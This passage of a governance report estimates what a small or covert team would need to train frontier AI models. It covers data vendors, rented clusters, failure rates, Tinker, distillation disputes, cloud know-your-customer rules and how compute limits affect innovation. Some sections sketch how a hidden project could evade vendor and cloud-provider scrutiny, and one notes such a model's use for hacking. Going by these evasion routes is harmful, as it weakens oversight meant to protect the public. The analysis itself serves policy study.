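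### What a small team would spend

The costs below come from the documented cases, with some guesses where developers haven't published figures.

| Work | Example | People | Approximate cost | What can reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | FineWeb, 15 trillion tokens | 8 authors | $160,000 of compute, plus salaries | Downloading the finished dataset |
| Preference labels | Llama 2, 1.4 million comparisons | about 118 full-time for a year (estimate) | $5 million (estimate) | Labels from AI models |
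| Tasks and graders | DeepSeek V3.2, 24,667 coding tasks | not published | $5 million to $49 million at market prices | Automated production from public code |

Suppose a team uses FineWeb as it is, produces its coding tasks automatically, and buys 2,000 expert tasks and replicas of ten office programs. At the prices above, the tasks would cost $0.4 million to $4 million and the replicas $0.2 million to $3 million. Collecting as many human comparisons as Meta did would add $5 million, though using AI labels instead would cost very little. The total would range from under $1 million to $12 million, not counting the team's own salaries. That is at most about 1% of what a leading lab reportedly spends on human data.

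For that money, the team would get a model trained on far fewer professions, which fits the uneven test results of the small companies.

### Would the labelers give a project away?

The people who do this work often don't know whom it is for. The 凤凰网 feature follows a writer, under the pseudonym Katya, who joined several hundred others on a Mercor project to write prompts, ideal answers and lists of criteria. She had signed a contract and agreed to a background check and monitoring software on her computer, but her managers referred to the customer only as "the client". A few days later the project was canceled without explanation. Workers like her could tell an investigator what skills the customer wanted, but not its name. Job boards provide similar information. AITraining.jobs counted 3,988 open positions with a stated hourly rate on December 4, 2026.

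The vendor is more useful to investigators because it knows at least which company is paying. The other labs' decision to leave Scale suggests that a vendor can learn a lot from its customers' orders. If governments restricted frontier training, they could require data companies to identify their customers and report large orders, much as banks must report suspicious payments. That would be practical with a few big firms such as Mercor and Surge.

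A small order would be much harder to spot. Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 start-ups selling environments, nearly all with fewer than 20 employees. Vendors also sell across borders. The same analysts believe Surge has sold to the Chinese labs Moonshot and Z.ai, and The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor wants Chinese model developers as customers. China also has its own suppliers, including one that investors valued at $1 billion on $30 million of orders, according to The Information's *Why China’s Answer to Surge AI Got a $1 Billion Valuation*.

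Ordinary companies are starting to buy the same services. Foody writes that businesses can now adapt open models to their own work with a fraction of a frontier lab's resources. Mercor expects AI start-ups and large corporations to bring in more revenue than foundation-model developers by 2028. A covert team could pose as an insurer that wants a better claims assistant, and its order for a few thousand expert tasks would look normal, though an order worth hundreds of millions of dollars would look unusual.

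A team could also avoid vendors altogether. DeepSeek listed only 31 data annotators for V3, few enough for a covert project to employ directly, and AI labels and automatically generated tasks could reduce that number further. The resulting model would probably be strong in mathematics and programming but weaker in law, finance and office work. That would be a serious handicap for a company selling a general assistant, but would matter much less to a group that wanted a model for breaking into computers, because software can often check whether an attack works.

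## Can rented clusters and managed services replace an infrastructure team?

A small team can download or buy most of its data, but it still has to keep thousands of chips working together for weeks. Large labs employ infrastructure engineers to do this. A team that trains a conventional model on a few thousand common chips can rent the cluster and leave much of this work to the provider. Renting is a weaker substitute for engineers when the design is new, the chips are unusual or the training run is among the largest in the world. Renting also lets an outside company know who the customer is and how many chips it is using.

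### What infrastructure engineers do

A frontier model does not fit in one chip's memory, so engineers first have to split it across many chips. Meta combined four methods to train Llama 3 405B, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Chips in the same server shared the arithmetic within each layer, which requires constant communication. Other groups of chips divided up long texts. Meta also divided the layers into blocks, and each set of chips ran its block and passed the results to the next set. The cluster held many copies of this whole arrangement, and each copy trained on different data.

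A pipeline leaves chips idle while the first results work their way through it. Meta gives this formula for the waste:

idle time / working time = (P − 1) / (V × M)

P is the number of pipeline stages, M is the number of small batches that pass through in a row, and V is the number of separate blocks of layers at each stage. With 8 stages, 16 batches and one block per stage, the ratio is 7/16, or 44%. Splitting each stage into four blocks lowers the ratio to 11%, but the chips then pass results along more often. Meta's engineers wrote software to predict the speed and memory use of different arrangements because there were too many to try.

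They also had to keep communication from making the chips wait. In Meta's newer network, a message to a chip in another building takes 30 times as long as one to a chip in the same rack. Engineers therefore keep the most frequent exchanges inside a server and schedule the slower ones during calculations.

When a chip fails, software or a person must find the faulty machine, swap in a spare and restart the whole job from the last checkpoint. Slow chips can be harder to find than failed ones, because the job keeps running.

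### Failures at Meta, then and now

Meta trained Llama 3 405B on 16,384 Nvidia H100s. Over 54 days, the job stopped 466 times. Meta had planned 47 of these interruptions, mostly for maintenance. Of the 419 unexpected ones, about 78% came from confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Even so, the cluster spent more than 90% of its time on useful training. Staff had to intervene significantly only three times, because software that Meta's engineers had written handled the other interruptions.

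Meta has since improved on this record. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a recurring job on about 32,000 chips that spent 95% to 97% of its time training. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, reached 97% over three months on 9,600 chips, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026).

Automation works less well on silent errors, where a chip keeps running but produces wrong results. In the 32,000-chip job, 37 interruptions came from such errors or from calculations that broke down numerically. Engineers traced them to seven machines, and finding a cause took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighboring parameters out of 2 trillion suddenly jumped to enormous values. Google estimated that silent errors affected its Gemini training every week or two, according to *LLM-PRISM* (2026).

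### Why 2,000 chips are much easier than 100,000

If each chip fails independently at the same average rate, the expected time between failures shrinks in proportion to the number of chips:

time between failures = chip-hours per failure / number of chips

The Llama 3 run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or one every 3.1 hours. It used 16,384 chips, so there was one failure per 51,000 chip-hours or so, which is almost six years of running for a single chip. At that rate, a cluster of 2,000 such chips would fail about once every 25 hours, and a cluster of 100,000 about once every 30 minutes.

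If the team saves a checkpoint every half hour and needs another half hour to restart, each failure loses about 45 minutes, with 30 spent restarting and, on average, 15 minutes of training lost. A cluster of 2,000 chips would lose 3% of its time this way. A cluster of 100,000 would spend about half its time restarting and would have to repeat much of the work it did between restarts.

Real clusters vary widely around this estimate. *TrainMover* (2024) cites a Meta figure of 7.9 hours between failures for jobs on 1,024 chips, which implies one every 4 hours on 2,000. The rate in Meta's newer 32,000-chip job implies one every 42 hours for a cluster that size, assuming eight chips per server. Salpekar and colleagues report a failure every 18 minutes on 100,000 chips, which is more often than either the Llama 3 rate or the newer Meta rate implies.

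Restarting such a large job took Meta 10 minutes, even after a lot of work to speed it up. That left 8 minutes of training out of every 18, or 44%. The engineers therefore divided the cluster into several groups of thousands of chips, each with a complete copy of the model. When a chip fails, only its group stops. The others keep training, and the repaired group copies their latest parameters before it rejoins. This cut the delay to 3 minutes and raised useful training time to 80%. The paper has 23 authors, and the method required a new communication protocol, so a small team could not easily have developed it alongside its other work.

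A run on a few hundred or a few thousand chips can get by with much simpler methods. *LLM360 K2* (2025), which is unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2, describes an open project that trained a 65-billion-parameter model on 480 chips. Hardware failed almost every week. The team kept four spare servers beside the 60 in use, swapped one in after each failure and restarted from the latest checkpoint. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) says that a Spanish team resubmitted failed jobs by hand, and that ordinary scheduling software can automate most of this.

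### What a team can rent

The most basic service is bare chips. The provider supplies power, cooling, a network and machines that work on delivery, and the customer does everything else. An H100-class chip rents for roughly $2 an hour, the rate used for DeepSeek's runs. There is no obvious upper limit on size, since even OpenAI rents much of its capacity. *MCCL* (2026) names OpenAI among the companies racing to deploy single clusters of more than 100,000 chips, but a customer of that size brings its own infrastructure team.

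In a managed cluster, the provider also tests the machines, replaces those that fail and often restarts the job. Amazon's SageMaker HyperPod does this for clusters of up to thousands of chips, and Arcee used a similar arrangement with Prime Intellect to train Trinity Large on 2,048 chips. Providers usually negotiate prices for clusters this large. Renting 2,000 chips for two months costs about $5.8 million at $2 per GPU-hour, so a hypothetical 10% surcharge for management would add $580,000, enough to pay two engineers for a year. The service may not save much money, but a team can sign a contract much faster than it can recruit two people who have run a large cluster.

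Training interfaces handle still more of the work. The best-known is Tinker, from Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati. The company's *Tinker* page describes four main commands, which generate responses from the model, work out how its parameters should change, apply the changes and save the result. The customer writes an ordinary program that decides what data to send, how to score the responses and when to use each command. The program can run on a laptop while Tinker spreads the calculations over its own chips. If a chip fails, Tinker moves the work to another one, which delays the customer's program only slightly.

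Tinker's main limitation is that it trains an adapter, a small addition to an existing model, instead of changing all the model's parameters. The method is called LoRA, and for each large table of parameters W it works like this:

W_new = W + B × A

W stays fixed, and training changes only the two narrow tables B and A. If W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it holds 67 million numbers. With a width of 32, B and A together hold about 520,000, less than 1% as many. Thinking Machines reports that, with the right settings, this method learns as well as full fine-tuning. But a customer can't use the method to pretrain a new model or try out a new architecture.

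Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* page lists training prices from about $0.40 per million tokens, for a small OpenAI open-weight model, to $32 for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Training Kimi K3.1 Pro on a billion tokens would therefore cost $32,000, plus $25 for every million tokens it generates during reinforcement learning. Very few small teams could afford the hardware to train a model this large themselves.

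The same prices look expensive for heavy use. Tinker's listed price for DeepSeek V3.1, which is the same size as V3, is $3.72 per million tokens. At that price, processing V3's 14.8 trillion pretraining tokens would cost $55 million, about ten times what DeepSeek's GPU-hours would have cost to rent. Huynh (2026), whose employer sells a competing cloud service, estimates in *Tinker Model Pricing* that for small models Tinker costs two to four times as much as renting chips, but that it is cheap for short experiments and large mixture-of-experts models.

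| Service | Price | Documented scale | What the customer must still know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare rented chips | roughly $2 per GPU-hour | 100,000 chips or more, for the largest labs | how to split the model, find faults and restart, as well as everything below |
| Managed cluster | usually negotiated | 2,048 chips for Arcee | architecture, training code, and how to tell a bad recipe from a bad machine |
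| Tinker | $0.40 to $32 per million training tokens | models of up to 2.8 trillion parameters | data, scoring, training settings and evaluation |

### Free software

Teams that rent chips do not have to write their training software from scratch. Nvidia's free Megatron software splits a model across chips in the main ways that Meta used for Llama 3. TorchTitan, from PyTorch's developers, does much the same with simpler code that is easier to change. In early 2025 DeepSeek released several of its tools, including DeepEP, which moves tokens between the sub-networks of a mixture-of-experts model, and DualPipe, which schedules pipeline work so that communication overlaps with calculation. Other teams can therefore reuse part of the engineering that kept V3's chips busy.

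Teams that use free software still need people who can adapt it. *FFTrainer* (2025) reports that when a job restarts on 2,048 chips, the standard software can take over 1,000 seconds just to number the machines. Meta's customized communication software connects 98,000 chips in about 200 seconds. A small team can tolerate a slow restart once a day, so it has less need for people who can make such changes.

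### How many people this saves

Arcee is the clearest case. Trinity Large's credits include seven Prime Intellect employees. If they mainly ran the cluster and its software, then without them Arcee would have needed about 20 people of its own for the daily work instead of 13. Prime Intellect's staff can also move on to the next customer after the run, whereas Arcee would have had to keep paying its own specialists.

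The savings are larger in post-training. A third of R1's core contributors worked on its reinforcement learning system, and customers can now rent much of that function through Tinker. Mercor, the data company, used Tinker to train Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra on 1,240 professional tasks. After 60 rounds of reinforcement learning, the model solved 110 of 480 test tasks, up from 55. Chroma, which makes search software for AI applications, trained a search agent with Tinker, and its technology chief doubts that such a small team could have done it otherwise. Thinking Machines chose these examples for its website, so they are probably among the best results. Both projects also started from a finished or base model that someone else had trained.

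Two to four infrastructure engineers and a good provider would probably be enough for a full pretraining run that uses a known design on about 2,000 chips. This is a guess based on the cases above, and nobody has published a careful comparison.

The savings shrink when the team tries something new. A provider can replace a broken chip, but it can't easily tell why a customer's model has stopped learning. In the first ten days of the Trinity run, the problem was in the model, and Arcee's researchers had to fix it. New features can also break working code. ByteDance's engineers ran into several code failures when they first added training on long texts to a large run, according to *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025). Their system could automatically return to an earlier version of the code, but people still had to fix the new one.

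New or unusual chips cause similar problems, as Arcee found with its B300s and DeepSeek reportedly found with Huawei's chips. Nvidia reports that Arcee also wrote custom low-level code to make Trinity run faster for its customers. For record-size training runs, the necessary tools may not exist outside a few labs until one of them publishes its methods, as Meta did. A small team can therefore rent most of what it needs to follow the leading labs, but much less of what it would need to overtake them.

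### What the provider can see

Every provider of bare chips knows who is paying, how many chips they rent and for how long. It can recognize a large training run without reading any code, because thousands of chips work at full power for weeks and pause together to save checkpoints or exchange results. At Meta, such pauses changed the data center's power use by tens of megawatts at once. A run on 2,000 chips would cause much smaller swings, but the provider could still measure them.

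The provider of a managed service also receives crash reports, and its staff are often in contact with the customer. Tinker processes the training examples themselves, so its operator could in principle examine what a customer is teaching the model. A covert team would probably avoid Tinker for that reason, or use it only for harmless-looking parts of the job. But for each service the team gives up, it has to hire people to do that work, and they would also learn about the project.

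Providers have commercial reasons to check customers, and chip makers are now giving them more. Nvidia requires smaller cloud companies to list their customers and each one's capacity needs before it allocates them chips, according to Faisal (2026) in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, citing The Information. It has also told foreign clouds to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China, Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*. Some sellers of Nvidia chips refuse to supply clouds that rent any capacity to Chinese firms, according to Stan (2026) in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*.

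Nvidia can make these demands because its chips are scarce. The Information's *Unpacking the Mystery of Getting Chip Allocation From Nvidia* mentions growing questions about a possible glut next year. In a glut, cloud providers with idle machines would have less reason to turn customers away.

### What the law requires

The United States has no general rule requiring cloud companies to identify customers who train large models. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report certain large training runs (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2024). AGORA's database entry, *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, still listed it as not enacted in a version based on a March 2025 copy. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, was still calling for mandatory screening in December 2026, according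 to The News International's *Microsoft urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers* (2026). Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) proposes that providers find out who is obtaining frontier-scale compute and who ultimately controls it, with common minimum standards across countries.

A narrower rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19, 2026. It requires a license to supply advanced chips to overseas data centers that rent a significant amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Chip exporters and data centers must investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers. Data centers that already serve such companies have 90 days to obtain a license if they want to continue.

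The rule measures computing power by "total processing performance", a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each value it processes. The threshold is 12 million for a single data center or several that operate as one, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. Running at 40% of peak speed, those chips could supply the compute used for Magic's half-million-dollar base model within six days. They would need about four months to supply as much as DeepSeek-V3's pretraining used.

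A patient Chinese customer could therefore do a lot of training below the threshold. The rule does not apply to private teams from unlisted countries, however many chips they rent. These teams would face only the provider's own checks, which a funded, legitimate-looking start-up could probably pass.

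## How much easier is it to repeat a known recipe than to go beyond the frontier?

Repeating a documented recipe takes perhaps a tenth of the people and compute used to find it, and sometimes much less. The one-tenth estimate comes from Nathan Lambert, who worked on Ai2's Tülu 3. Creating the Tülu 3 recipe took more than 20 people and several months of experiments, while two to four engineers could apply it.

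The two jobs also need different people. Ai2's team was mostly researchers because most of the techniques were unknown when it started, but a team that only repeats known techniques can be mostly engineers. Lambert advises against training a state-of-the-art model of more than 7 billion parameters with fewer than 500 H100s. At $2 per GPU-hour, 500 H100s would cost about $8.8 million a year. The number of GPUs needed should fall as more people learn how to train on the outputs of stronger models.

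Lambert's tenfold ratio may be too low for pretraining. Magic spent at least $20 million on its five largest runs, which led to a recipe that matched DeepSeek V4-Pro's base model for $0.5 million. Magic hasn't published the recipe, but anyone who obtained it could repeat the result for about a fortieth of what those runs cost.

### Competing with a tenth of the compute

Most followers are somewhere between copying and leading. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (April 2026) examines whether they can make up for having a tenth of the leaders' compute. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Followers can invent better methods than the leaders, copy the leaders' methods, or train on the outputs of the leaders' models. Each of these narrows the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader.

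Epoch AI expects the companies with the most compute to innovate at least as fast as the rest. The leaders can test more ideas, and they pay better. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. OpenAI and Google also produced many of the most important advances, including scaling laws and reasoning models. But scarce compute encourages invention too. DeepSeek found a way to cut the memory a model needs and developed a reinforcement learning algorithm that uses less compute. A company with small training runs also loses less when a risky idea fails.

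Magic's pretraining results, which came out five months later, are a counterexample, unless OpenAI or Anthropic had already found similar improvements without telling anyone.

Copying can be very fast once a leader has shown that something is possible. Several labs released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, and some used several times less compute. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, including its base model, and guesses that o1 took ten times as much. It also reports a rumor that Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks of o1's announcement. But Anthropic already had a frontier base model and a staff that knew how to train it, so even if the rumor is true, it is weak evidence of how long a new team would take.

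A follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it, while the leaders kept improving. It would also have to find out which details matter. MiniMax and Zhipu use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which they presumably wouldn't do if they could copy a finished recipe. The leaders can copy too, especially from companies that publish their methods and release their models.

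Epoch AI concludes that training on a leader's outputs is the most effective of the three, but that all three together probably can't close a tenfold gap in compute. It admits that the evidence is thin and that it could be wrong.

### What distillation can transfer

Distillation originally meant training a small model to match a larger one's probabilities for every possible next token. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains that the word now usually means training on a stronger model's outputs alone, which developers tend to collect through a paid interface. The weaker model learns from these outputs the same way it learned from web pages, but they are far more relevant to the skill it lacks.

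DeepSeek did this with R1. It had R1 produce most of a set of 800,000 examples, averaging about 5,000 tokens each, and trained smaller open-weight models on these 4 billion tokens. For a 32-billion-parameter student, the 6ND rule gives the compute for one pass through the data:

C ≈ 6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (4 × 10⁹) ≈ 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP

An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed would need about 530 hours for this and cost around $1,100. Epoch AI lists the results for student models based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. AIME and MATH test competition mathematics, and GPQA tests science with questions on which guessing would score 25%.

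| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter student kept nearly all of R1's score on MATH but lost almost a third of its score on GPQA. Small models can learn how to work through a problem from relatively little text, but they can store fewer facts than large ones. Epoch AI calculates that distillation saved several orders of magnitude of pretraining compute on MATH but only several-fold on GPQA. It thinks a several-fold saving is plausible across a broad range of tasks. A team that wanted a model for one narrow purpose could save much more.

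Followers must also do their own reinforcement learning if they want a capable agent, because a model learns a good deal from its own mistakes that it can't learn by copying another model's successes. Distillation therefore cuts the cost of post-training, but followers still need tasks, graders and people who can run the process.

Distillation is much less useful for taking the lead than for catching up. It trains a student model to imitate a teacher model, and the developer of the world's best model has no better teacher to imitate. The leaders use distillation mainly to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. A follower could in principle catch up through distillation and then overtake the leader, but only with ideas of its own. The leaders can also keep their best models to themselves.

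### The accusations of 2026

Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Because Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, the three companies went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

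According to Anthropic, some of DeepSeek's requests were for Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished responses, or to grade answers against rubrics so that it could serve as a reward model.

If each exchange contained 10,000 tokens, as Lambert suggests, MiniMax got more than 100 billion tokens, at least 25 times the number DeepSeek used in distilling R1. At $15 per million tokens, 100 billion would cost $1.5 million. Lambert thinks that much data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. At 10,000 tokens per exchange, DeepSeek collected only 1.5 billion tokens, too few to explain much of V4's general ability.

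Moonshot's public denials concern a later accusation, that it copied Claude Fable to make Kimi K3. The News International's *US accuses China's Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic Fable* (2026) reports that White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios made this accusation in July and said Moonshot had built an internal platform for distilling American models. *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026) reports that Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's enterprise business, denied that K3 was a distilled copy and credited a new architecture. Dean Ball of OpenAI, who criticized K3 for other reasons, conceded that distillation could not account for its performance.

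Another Moonshot employee, Randy Xia, pointed out that Fable had come out on July 1 and K3 on July 15, and joked that training a new frontier model in 15 days would be a world record (华尔街见闻, *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*). This is a good reply to the charge that Moonshot copied K3 wholesale from Fable, since nobody could pretrain a model with 2.8 trillion parameters in that time. But it doesn't rule out some late post-training on Fable's outputs or earlier use of older Claude models.

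Outside researchers also complained that the White House had offered no evidence (Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). China's Commerce Ministry rejected the accusation and argued that companies in both countries distill models, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, a translation by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. The dispute grew in September, when several American agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation, the ministry called the charges groundless (Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*), and OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distilling models (Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

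Anthropic has detailed records of who used its service, so its counts are probably better evidence than the White House's claim. But Anthropic competes with these companies and supports export controls, and outsiders can't inspect its records. The counts also don't show how much the outputs helped. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither the agencies nor Anthropic measured distillation's contribution to Chinese AI as a whole. The essay *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that outputs from frontier models are an excellent way to start teaching a model to reason, but that Chinese labs would not slow down much without them.

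A covert team needs Claude less than MiniMax did in February. Lambert observes in *How distillation is used today* that the best open-weight models are now strong enough to serve as teachers. The team could download one and run it on its own machines, where no company would see its requests. It could also use the older form of distillation, which needs the teacher's full output probabilities.

### New ideas often start small

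A team that wants to pass the leaders has to find ideas it can't learn from others. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much hardware that takes. Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, listed 36 pretraining innovations that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in V3. For each one, Barnett added up the compute used to train every model in the original paper's experiments, including the comparison models.

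About half of the 36 innovations required less computing capacity than eight H100s provide. About half also used no more total compute than OpenAI used for GPT-2, roughly 10²¹ FLOP, but the two groups are not the same. Nine innovations used almost no total compute because they were faster ways of doing the same arithmetic, though some of these needed hundreds of chips for a short test. The Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, took only 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which eight H100s could do in under four hours.

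Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow the discovery of better methods dramatically. However, recent ideas have needed much more compute. Among innovations that needed a significant amount, the compute required grew about 2.5-fold a year. Eight of the listed innovations date from 2024, and seven of those used at least 6.6 × 10²² FLOP, or eight months on eight H100s. The exception was DeepSeek's method for balancing sub-networks, which Arcee later adapted. DeepSeek's technique for saving memory took 1.56 × 10²³ FLOP, or a year and a half on eight H100s.

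These sums would not deter a well-funded private team. The most expensive entry, a Meta method for training a model to predict several tokens at once, used 3.85 × 10²³ FLOP, compute that would cost about $530,000 to rent. But Barnett counts only the experiments in the published paper, which leaves out the failures that came before it, later tests at larger scale, and everything that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google kept secret.

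### The biggest gains appear at scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues at MIT (2025) tried to account for an earlier estimate that better methods had made pretraining 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without particular improvements to measure how much each one contributed.

Most improvements saved less than half the compute. Together, the changes the team tested made a small Transformer 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, an earlier kind of network that reads text one token at a time. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Adding published estimates for better data and other changes brought the total to about 76, far below 22,000.

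The team suspected that some improvements become more valuable as models grow. It defined the gain f(C) so that the new method, using compute C/f(C), does as well as the old method using C. Suppose that each method's error, above some minimum, falls as a power of compute, with exponent α for the old method and β for the new one. Setting the two errors equal gives:

f(C) = k × C^(1 − α/β)

Here k is a constant. The gain is the same at every scale if α and β are equal, and grows with scale if β is larger. For example, if α is 80% of β, every hundredfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by 2.5.

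The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM did grow in this way. Extended to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, it came to 352-fold for an early Transformer. A better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data, known as Chinchilla scaling, multiplied that by 3.7, and the improvements that work equally well at any scale added another factor of 2.6. The total is about 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, the two improvements that depend on scale account for 88% of it:

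log(352 × 3.7) / log(3,360) ≈ 0.88

Gundlach and colleagues infer that large developers have gained much more from better methods than small developers have, and that limits on compute might slow progress substantially. Their largest Transformer had 29 million parameters, so the estimate for 2023 extrapolates very far beyond their experiments. They did not test different datasets, and their analysis stops before reasoning models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers another explanation for the pattern: developers may have found methods that favor large models because they were building large models. Researchers with less compute might have looked for other methods.

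Barnett's and Gundlach's measurements are compatible, although the two seem to disagree about whether limiting compute would work. Barnett measured the compute needed to first test an idea, while Gundlach's team measured the idea's value when others used it with more compute. The Transformer took little compute to invent and became most valuable at scale. Chinchilla scaling took 10²³ FLOP to find by Barnett's estimate, about 2,600 times as much as the Transformer, because it concerns scale. It replaced a rule from OpenAI that was wrong partly because OpenAI had derived it from models that were too small.

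A team with eight chips can therefore have a valuable idea but be unable to confirm that it works at scale. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites senior Google researchers who say that many ideas work well in small experiments but scale poorly, and Magic found the same with tricks for tiny models. Scher considers a cluster of eight H100s effectively undetectable, but a team that has to test its ideas on thousands of chips would be easier to find.

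But the MIT study found the limited gains at a very small scale, 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP, which one H100 can do in less than half a minute. The 2023 level of compute, at which the gain reaches 3,360, would cost about $18,000 to rent today. Magic's half-million-dollar run used 12 times as much compute. A private team with a few million dollars is well inside the range where the Transformer and Chinchilla scaling give large gains, and it can use both for free because they are public. It would be at a disadvantage in finding the next method of this kind, particularly one that looks useless below the scale of a frontier run. A leader that finds such a method may also keep it secret, and *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) warns that this could slow the followers considerably.

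### Copying AlphaFold and designing a bomb

Biology provides a good test of how much outsiders can reconstruct when a leader reveals little more than that something works. In late 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 won a protein-shape prediction competition by a wide margin. DeepMind described the general design but not the exact architecture or training methods. Academics led from David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington built their own version, RoseTTAFold, and published it within seven months, on the same day as DeepMind's full paper.

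Epoch AI estimates from a published chart that the average accuracy score was 80% for RoseTTAFold and 90% for AlphaFold 2. The academics who built RoseTTAFold trained it for four weeks on 64 GPUs, or about 43,000 GPU-hours. Epoch AI estimates that this was roughly half of AlphaFold 2's compute, though the estimate depends heavily on how fast it assumes the chips ran.

The case shows how much a hint can help people who already know the field. Baker's laboratory had worked on protein structures for more than two decades, and it had public data and an agreed way to score its results. It also didn't need a large cluster. Even AlphaFold 2 took only about a thousandth of the compute that DeepSeek used to pretrain V3, so the academics could try again after a failed run. Even with these advantages, they didn't match DeepMind before it published the details. A new team copying a frontier language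 model would have a much bigger engineering job and a less exact target.

The Nth Country Experiment used people with far less experience. In 1964 the nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, hired two young physicists to design a credible nuclear weapon. *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)* (Wellerstein, 2012) recounts that they had public information and computer support, and that a third physicist took part later. After about three person-years they had a design for an implosion bomb. Participants learned that it would have been about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb if built and tested, according to the National Security Archive's *1960s "Nth Country Experiment"* (2003).

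Nobody built the design. The summary report, which Frank edited, includes a critique by two Livermore physicists, whose calculations disagreed with the design in some respects. They used computer programs that the young physicists could not use. The Nuclear Museum points out that heavy redactions hide how serious the disagreement was. Livermore staff had also run experiments for the young physicists on request, using only public techniques, and few outsiders could count on that kind of help.

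The experiment also left out engineering and manufacturing. A real bomb project would have needed plutonium, which is hard to make and which governments guard closely. The closest equivalent for an AI project is a large number of advanced chips, which a private team can rent. The team can also test its design by training a model, without an explosion that would reveal the project. Public knowledge is therefore more useful to a covert AI team than it was to Livermore's physicists.

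In both cases, though, the outsiders were trying to do something others had already done. The physicists were trying to design a weapon that had existed for 19 years, and any bomb with a militarily useful yield would have counted as success. A team trying to match DeepSeek-V3 would be in a similar position, except that it could also download the original, while a team trying to surpass every existing model would have no proven result to aim for.

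## Can money buy what an experienced organization has?

Money can buy a place near the frontier. Elon Musk's xAI got there in under two years, though it has struggled to stay. Other labs with famous founders and billions of dollars have released nothing, or models far behind the leaders. A company can buy chips and pay salaries and still not know which experimental results to trust, how to combine many people's work in one model, or what to do when a large run fails. It can hire people who know these things, but they need time to become a team.

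### Two views of what is scarce

Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* argued in November 2025 that even the best ideas would fail without billions of dollars' worth of infrastructure. Training a frontier model could already cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Founders who had left the big companies might therefore end up selling their start-ups to one of those companies.

The other view is that working habits, judgment and tacit knowledge take years to build. In Interconnects, Nathan Lambert credits Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google's Gemini team with a culture in which managers base decisions on test results. Google took the longest to develop that culture, after several reorganizations and muddled launches, although it had more chips and researchers than almost anyone.

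Lambert also considers compute the largest factor in success. The two views differ on what happens once a company has enough chips. If capital alone determines success, the company should catch up about as fast as it can build data centers, but if experience also matters, companies with similar budgets should get quite different results.

### xAI caught up quickly and then slipped

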